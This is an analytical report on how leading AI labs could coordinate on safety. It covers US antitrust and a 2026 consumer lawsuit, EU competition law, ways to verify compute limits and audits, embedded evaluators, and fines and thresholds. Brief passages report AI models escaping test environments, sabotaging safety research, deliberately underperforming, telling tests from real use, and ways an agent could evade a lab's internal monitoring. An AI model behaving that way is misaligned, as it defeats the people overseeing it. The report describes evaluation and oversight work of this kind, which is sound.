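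The administration reacted coldly. On September 15 Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption, which is more than Amodei had asked for in public. Even before the request, in April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's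 *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

An exemption by itself would do little to protect the leading labs from competitors, because if they agreed to slow down, a start-up outside the agreement would find it easier to catch up. Ferguson's argument depends on combining the exemption with regulation, and how much the labs' proposals would burden small companies is a separate dispute.

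A better reason for suspicion is that a joint limit on training could save the labs a great deal of money. Each lab spends heavily on computing power largely because its rivals do. A limit would let all of them spend less while they kept charging customers for existing models. These savings don't make a limit a bad idea, but they explain why an enforcer would want to know who had set it and when it would end.

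The request for an exemption also drew criticism outside the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a "ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. Most opposed having Congress write a formal exemption for AI but saw value in agency guidance. One expert noted that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

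### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement, and a jury trial. The alleged victims include paying AI subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

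The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It describes the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In this account, Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of work helped to confirm it. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, which the engineers' case makes unnecessary.

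Public statements can support a claim like this. In 2016 a judge allowed passengers to pursue a case accusing the four largest US airlines of limiting flights after executives had publicly praised "discipline" on capacity. But a complaint has to suggest an actual agreement, because companies may legally make similar choices for their own reasons. The labs had all just seen AI models escape from test environments, which could explain why their leaders called for caution in the same week. Musk also didn't promise to delay anything when he replied "Dario is right".

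Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work that had already begun. Whether that work was legal depends on what it involved. If the companies were comparing security methods, it was probably legal, but if they were discussing launch dates, they have a serious legal problem. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs would normally be able to demand internal documents that could show what the companies discussed.

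The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which has become harder since they sued. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November, and neither Google nor xAI has announced a slowdown. OpenAI's own safety incidents were an obvious cause of its pauses. Even if an agreement existed, a subscriber would struggle to prove which better model the agreement had kept off the market, and its value.

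The complaint is weakest where it uses the waiver request as evidence of guilt. A company that wants to obey the law has good reason to ask for permission before it acts, and courts generally protect requests to the government. As of early December, no ruling had been publicly reported.

### The position in Europe

An American waiver wouldn't protect the labs in the European Union, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's governing treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission applied this rule when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made the air dirtier, whereas a safety pause is meant to protect the public, but the case shows that companies can form an illegal cartel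 by restricting technology alone.

The treaty allows an agreement if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Until 2004, companies could submit a plan to the Commission and receive an individual exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and they can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they are wrong. Constantin concluded that Europe has no waiver to grant, and that the only soft safe harbor it has created since 2004 for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

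The European Commission no longer grants individual exemptions, but it can still give informal guidance on new questions. In 2020 it sent a comfort letter to drug makers that were cooperating to prevent shortages during the pandemic. Its general guidelines also accept many open, voluntary technical standards. None of this would reliably protect an agreement between labs to limit training.

### How much the law deters

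Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The labs' actions support him. Several share information through the Frontier Model Forum, and eleven days after the Buist suit, six companies still signed the White House accord, which commits them to regular meetings about safety standards. A lab that blames competition law for its failure to share an incident report is probably making an excuse.

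The opposing argument is that uncertainty about the law stops labs from cooperating even where cooperation would be legal. An engineer who has to wait weeks for a lawyer's approval may never call a counterpart at another lab. The Just Security article calls fear of antitrust law a central reason why labs don't cooperate more, though much of its evidence comes from the labs and from people who want a new law.

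The most convincing example is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. American labs lose money when Chinese companies do this to their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to fight it together. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. Such concerns can surely also discourage cooperation that would reduce profits, which labs have less commercial reason to pursue.

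Damages may deter labs less than they appear to. In an invented example, four labs each have 25 million subscribers, and an illegal pause costs each subscriber $2. The total loss is $200 million, so tripled damages would be $600 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one lab. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in a little over three days. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe wouldn't refuse a pause because of those damages alone. But claims from business customers could be much larger, the case could last for years, and executives would worry about prison even if prosecutors were unlikely to charge them.

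Legal uncertainty can also discourage modest plans that the government might welcome. A recent executive order asks labs to give officials 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Suppose Alder and Birch would both accept 60 days, but neither wants to wait longer than the other. Agreeing to wait the extra month could count as restricting output, so their lawyers may tell them not to discuss it. If Congress required every lab to wait 60 days, they would not need an agreement.

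## How can rivals check that a rule is being kept?

Restraint lasts only if each lab expects to notice fairly soon when another cheats. Verification is how rivals or other outsiders establish that a company is keeping a rule, and how hard it is depends mostly on what the rule covers. If Congress made every lab wait 60 days before releasing a new model, labs could check on each other by looking at their rivals' websites. Most other rules concern what happens inside a company, where rivals can't look.

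| What the rule covers | What a checker needs to see | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | How many chips ran, for how long, and what they computed | Chip purchases, buildings and electricity, but not what the chips computed |
| Results of safety tests | The model, the test conditions and the full transcripts | Nothing before release; after that, anyone can test the public version |
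| Security of model weights | Access controls, staff habits and the results of attempted break-ins | Usually nothing until someone steals the weights, and perhaps not then |
| Use of models inside the company | Which staff and AI agents use which models, and for what | Almost nothing |
| Pace of automated research | How much of the research AI does, and how much faster it goes | Almost nothing until a better model appears |

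A limit on training is the easiest rule to check from outside, because training a frontier model takes expensive chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity. A limit on the pace of automated research is the hardest, because two labs could spend the same amount on computing while AI did a tenth of the research at one and most of it at the other.

### Counting chips

Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Birch has 100,000 AI chips. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100. Together they deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ a second. Reaching the limit takes

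10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

A newcomer could hardly hide such a run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The chip maker, the power company and the bank would all know about it. A run on fewer chips would be easier to hide but much slower, taking 289 days with 10,000 chips and almost eight years with 1,000.

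An established lab can hide a secret run much more easily, because everyone already knows that it owns the chips. If Birch has a million chips, a secret run would use a tenth of them for a month, and the building and the electricity bill would look much the same as if those chips were answering customers' questions. So although rivals can find a secret lab by counting chips, they need records of what the chips were doing to find a secret run at a known lab.

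Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to get such records. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the chip's owner would keep a log of the training that produced those weights. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, compare the fingerprints with the log, and rerun short stretches of training to check whether the log was accurate. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could keep chips off the inspectors' list.

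Random sampling is very good at detecting large secret runs. If a secret run uses 10% of Birch's chips and leaves a fingerprint on each, inspectors who check 44 chips at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one that was used. If the run uses 1%, they have to check 459 for the same chance. But this assumes that the list of chips is complete and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints, and both are hard to ensure.

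*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Many of the devices did not exist yet or had never faced a determined attacker. Using several methods at once partly makes up for this. Three methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch seven in eight, provided they fail for unrelated reasons.

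Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, then move to tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips once it works. To find hidden chips, they would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Their plan is for a treaty that would set a far lower training limit, 10²⁴ operations, and ban groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, Birch's 100,000 chips would reach that limit in seven hours, but 16 chips would take about five years, so missing a few small groups would do little harm.

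### Why the count gets less reliable

Compute accounting worked best when labs spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining, one long run with a recognizable pattern. Labs now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating practice answers. On a monitoring device, this can resemble serving customers. That makes it harder to distinguish training from the use of existing models, which is the first step in the monitoring Scher and colleagues propose.

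If the limit applies to each training run separately, Birch can spend 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and another 6 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning without breaking the rule, even though the model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total. Counting all the computation that went into a model closes this loophole. But inspectors then need records that only the company has, covering the model's whole training history and perhaps the older models whose outputs it learned from.

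Better training methods cause a more lasting problem. Suppose the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. Birch's 29-day run would take less than ten days a year later and about three days the year after that. Efficiency improved faster than this between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Either the limit has to keep falling, so that the rule applies to more and more developers, or the rule has to cover research into better methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research, but monitoring electricity use would not reveal an idea for a better training method.

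### Reading documents and testing models

The company produces most of the records, so an auditor has to decide how far to trust them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

| Level | How long | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in 2026? |
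|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Yes |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Several systems, samples of training logs, records of how the company uses its chips, and staff across the company | Yes, with investment |
| 3. High | Years | The inside of every model, and any area of concern | No |
| 4. Very high | Continuously | All systems, hardware and decision-making, in enough depth to detect active deception | No |

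Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes, but Brundage and colleagues thought they were less likely to find fraud. Catching mistakes may be all Alder needs in an assurance game, but it may not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because Birch then has a reason to deceive the auditor.

Even an accurate audit can mislead people about the company as a whole. An auditor may examine a well-guarded public product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. It may also store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who took them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

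The easiest check is to have an outsider read the company's own safety argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, using some non-public material, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. So a document review can catch a weak argument, even when the company has every reason to make a strong one, but it is much less likely to reveal that a test result is missing.

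Independent testers examine the model itself, but until recently they often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company could also submit one model and sell another. Under the second level of assurance, auditors would check for this by comparing the two models' statistical signatures.

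Models that recognize a test may behave better than they otherwise would. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examined whether four models would sabotage safety research when given the role of a research assistant inside an AI lab, and whether the models could tell a test from real use. The researchers could read the complete reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI has given reasoning traces to some other testers and reported that the traces helped reveal models deliberately underperforming. When two labs' models get equally good results, the results are more reassuring from a lab that shows testers its models' reasoning than from one that doesn't.

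Testing can be dangerous too, because testers who measure hacking skill need models with reduced safeguards and run thousands of trials that reward persistence. After its models misbehaved in such tests, Anthropic extended its stricter practices to outside partners that run such tests with their own tools, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### Evaluators inside the labs

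An evaluator embedded in a company can watch a model during training, see how the company uses it internally, and ask staff about things the documents leave out. Embedding evaluators is therefore the most promising way to check rules on internal use and automated research.

The idea grew out of a pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After the September promises, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported the main terms.

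OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
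| Staff and time | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
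| Redaction | Anthropic can remove preset kinds of sensitive information, and decides what counts | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information |

The third organization is METR, which will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and choose its own priorities within that run. The fourth, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked like contract work. He praised OpenAI's choice of partners but said the program did not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce also said its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

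The restrictions on talking to staff may matter most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. But an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to do so if OpenAI has to be involved.

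Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused. These rights are valuable because a rival can draw its own conclusions from a refusal.

Deep access has already produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. In an October 2026 report, METR described several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also disclosed that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, a gap that no test of a public model would have revealed. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

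METR examined the hardest item in the table of rules, the pace of automated research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But even with extensive access, its evaluators could say only that it was "plausible" the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule that took effect at that threshold would have led to an argument about whether it applied.

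A rule like Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is easier to check than a limit on the speed of research, because access logs can record who used a new model and when. An evaluator would still have to judge whether a permitted safety experiment was really capabilities research.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports reveal failures that have already happened. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, though it separately covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that injures nobody could also go unreported. The company has to notice an incident and decide that it qualifies, so a lab with poor monitoring may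 report fewer incidents than a careful one.

Whistleblowers can expose deliberate concealment, which audits often miss. A secret training run on 100,000 chips needs engineers. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people need to know, and with ten people the chance falls to 18%. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same fear or loyalty can keep everyone quiet.

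SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer whose job is only to keep a training run going might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, but breaking a private agreement between labs may not be illegal. A legal limit on training would therefore be easier to enforce through whistleblowers than a private agreement.

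OpenAI says its policy on raising concerns includes an anonymous hotline and forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The size of an unannounced training run is presumably a trade secret, so an employee who told Anthropic about it would take a much greater legal risk than one who told a regulator. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, welcomed the policy's separate procedure for safety concerns but could not tell whether the experts who review those concerns come from inside or outside the company. Rivals also learn nothing from an internal procedure unless the company tells them the result. The public learned of the internal warnings about OpenAI's poor monitoring only through the *New York Times*.

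### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

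- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the false reports rather than the people.

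The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, but the remedy is harder to copy. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent evaluators can examine the same AI model and honestly disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. Paying evaluators for accuracy makes little sense when nobody knows the right answer. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish the plants and many auditors to choose from, whereas only a few organizations can evaluate a frontier model. Because the experiment introduced several changes together, it can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

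Some parts would transfer easily. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a neutral body could choose the auditors from a qualified list. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests, which is the closest equivalent to remeasuring a chimney. Compute records suit this approach best because their figures can be checked against a correct answer.

Evaluators differ in their financial ties to the labs they test. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and equipment. AI companies have given METR access to their models and credit for using them. Accenture's independence is easier to question because it has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint group to help large companies adopt Claude. On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company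 expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed the same day by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the lab. Accenture's tests may still be sound, but a rival would have reason to want a second opinion.

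An evaluator that refuses payment still has a conflict of interest, because it depends on the lab for access and the lab can decline to renew that access after an embarrassing report. The letter therefore also asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues whatever the evaluator finds. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system for funding evaluators exists and plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support one.

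### Trade secrets

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could carelessly reveal to one company what the other is building. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see. OpenAI's rules for assessors include a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI model summarize it, though auditors would then have to trust the summary without seeing the original.

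Redaction protects secrets, but it may also keep the public from seeing the evidence for the conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would limit redaction to a few purposes, such as security and intellectual property, and set a time limit for the redaction process. Anthropic's categories for redaction are also fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them, and a competitor would find a neutral referee more convincing.

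Rivals need much less information than the public does. To check a training limit, Alder only needs to know that Birch stayed under it between two dates, and an auditor can certify that without revealing what Birch trained. Shavit's fingerprints similarly commit a lab to its records without showing anyone the model. A yes-or-no certificate also worries competition authorities less than an exchange of research plans would.

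As of late 2026, Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, which go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on a rule about internal models, Anthropic would not learn from Transluce whether OpenAI was keeping it.

Published findings can also arrive too late. METR's judgment about Anthropic's models as of July 15 came out on November 5, almost four months later. In the earlier repeated game, restraint could survive a four-month delay if the monthly chance of a decisive winner were 10%, but not if it were 20%. An auditor could shorten the delay by sending rivals a one-line notice as soon as it was sure of a breach, then publishing the full report after legal review.

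## How should a law set its thresholds and penalties so that no lab gains by evading it?

Once an inspector finds a breach, someone has to penalize the lab enough to make the breach unprofitable. Labs have few ways to punish each other, and competition law limits which punishments they may agree on. A legislature can order every lab above some threshold to wait a month, with or without the lab's agreement, and can fine any lab that doesn't wait.

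Such a law changes Alder's decision even if no court ever fines anyone. Alder feared that Birch would release first and sign up the hospitals. If Alder expects the law to make Birch wait too, both labs are delayed by the same month and neither loses customers to the other. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, says competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. A law removes most of that pressure between the labs it covers, and no lab can block the law by refusing to sign.

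The law has to require the expensive precaution itself and make a lab that skips it lose more than it gains. The laws passed so far mostly do neither.

### The laws so far

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
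| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large AI developers | Adopt a framework for reducing risks, undergo an independent audit every year | Signed on July 6, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Test models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

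*Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) explains that the yearly audit is the law's main advance. California and New York mostly rely on what companies publish about themselves.

A lab can obey SB 53 and still release a model with unfinished safeguards. The law requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Alder would break the law only if its framework had promised to finish the safeguards before release. This gives labs a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

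The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that prohibition and with maximum fines a tenth as large.

The European law comes closest to requiring the month's delay. It requires companies to reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the law doesn't say how much risk is too much, and under the code of practice each company proposes its own criteria. Anthropic, which supported the state laws, now considers transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

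### What the fines amount to

A lab with annual revenue of $50 billion earns about $95,000 a minute.

| Law | Who seeks or imposes the fine | Largest fine | Time the lab needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 minutes, then half an hour |
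| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

Suppose that releasing a month early would raise this lab's revenue by 5% for that month, or about $200 million. If the lab has an even chance of escaping a fine, the fine must exceed $400 million to deter it. To impose a fine that large under SB 53, a court would have to find more than 400 separate violations. Breaking the state laws can still embarrass a company, and a false safety report may expose it to lawsuits, but the laws' fines alone can't deter a profitable release.

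The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, which deters the lab if it sees more than a 13% chance of paying. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of revenue, and the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of Meta's revenue the year before. For the lab with $50 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be $500 million, which would deter it only if it saw more than a 40% chance of paying.

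A fine based on revenue also affects companies unevenly. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns more than $400 billion a year, mostly from advertising, so a 3% fine would be over $12 billion. A rival that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would risk only €15 million, even if it gained as much as Google by cheating. Basing the fine on the larger of revenue and research spending would reduce that difference.

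The right fine depends on what a lab stands to gain, and a lab that expects the next model to decide the race may think it has far more than $200 million at stake. Delaying the lab's next release may then work better than fining it. If Alder releases a model 30 days early and has an even chance of escaping punishment, a ban of more than 60 days on its next release would outweigh the expected advantage. The ban grows with the breach, and nobody has to estimate the lab's profit. But it fails if the race ends before the next model, and it hurts customers, who might persuade a government not to enforce it.

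Lawsuits by victims can add to the penalty. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough by itself. A lab may correctly expect that nobody will trace an attack to its model, and bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

### Staying just under the line

Many duties in French labor law, such as setting up a works council, begin when a company has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. Their main estimate of the loss to the country was 3.4% of GDP, because productive firms stayed too small and wages were slow to adjust. They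 put the loss at 0.9% if wages were fully flexible.

Some of these firms may have had more staff than they reported. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues later compared official records and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the bunching. So a law needs an independent count of whatever its threshold measures, as well as a sensible threshold.

The leading AI labs earn too much to fall below a revenue threshold of $500 million. But any of them could stay under a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations by planning a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵, and nobody could tell the resulting model from one trained with 1% more compute. A lab that would have landed just above the threshold therefore gives up little by staying under it, while one that wanted three times as much compute gives up a lot. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, which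 blocks the simplest way to get under the threshold by splitting up a model's training.

A revenue threshold spares start-ups, but it also misses a well-funded lab that has no products yet, as Safe Superintelligence, the company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was in its early years. A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, but the developer can influence the test.

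Lawmakers usually combine these measures, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" affects both how easily a lab can evade the law and which companies it covers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies above both the compute line and the revenue line, so a lab can escape those duties by staying below either one. If the law said "or", a lab would have to stay below both, but the law would also cover companies with high revenue and no AI development, such as supermarkets. A better law would use spending on AI research to exclude small firms, then cover any model that crosses either a compute line or a capability line.

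Tiers weaken the incentive to stay small. In the earlier example, compliance costs of $20 million meant that a firm just below the $500 million threshold had to grow by 40% to recover its former profit. If the first tier cost only $5 million, the firm would have to grow by 10%. Tiers work for duties that a law can divide, such as more frequent reports. A company can't usefully run part of a biological weapons test, so the most expensive duties will still begin at a sharp threshold.

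The threshold also has to change as training methods improve. SB 53 has a state department recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence shows that it is as capable as those above it. A company can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. This ties the European rule more closely to actual risk, but leads to more disputes over individual models.

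### Rules on pace

None of these laws limits how fast a lab may develop AI. Amodei proposed such limits on November 30, 2026, as part of five principles for legislation. Under these principles, companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the labs.

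His fourth principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, described the blocking powers as close to a license to train. He also wrote that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capabilities the same day but did not say who would enforce them.

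In August, the AI Futures Project had already set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. It would start with the simplest, a temporary pause, and move toward rules that need more preparation.

| Rule | What an inspector measures | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A pause, with all computing power reserved for customers | Whether the lab runs any other work | Generate training data before the pause and use it afterward |
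| Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What the lab's chips are doing | Disguise research as work for a customer, or call it safety research |
| A minimum age for models that help with AI research, such as nine months | When training ended, and which models the researchers use | Use a new model too small for the rule to cover, or have another company do the research |
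| A maximum risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Estimates by outside assessors | Put pressure on the assessors, or hide evidence from them |

Amodei's waiting period is a version of the third option. If it starts only when a model is "significantly" better, a lab could evade it by making several small improvements, each too minor to count, and using each one immediately. Starting the waiting period whenever the model's weights change would prevent this, but it would also delay harmless fixes.

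The rule might appeal to people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research, since they would expect a lab to lose little by using an older model. If they are wrong, the wait slows development when that matters most. The AI Futures Project also likes that the public would get a new model before the lab's own researchers could use it to develop the next one.

Minimum shares take effect sooner because they immediately reduce the computing power available for research. But a lab could get around this by selling computing time to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and sell that data to the lab. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

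To deter labs from passing off capabilities work as safety research, the project would require them to publish the code and results of any work that counted toward the 25%, so that rivals would benefit equally from any hidden advance. But labs would then keep their best production code out of these experiments, making the safety research less relevant to their real models. The project suggests starting at 5% while everyone learns how much secrecy to allow.

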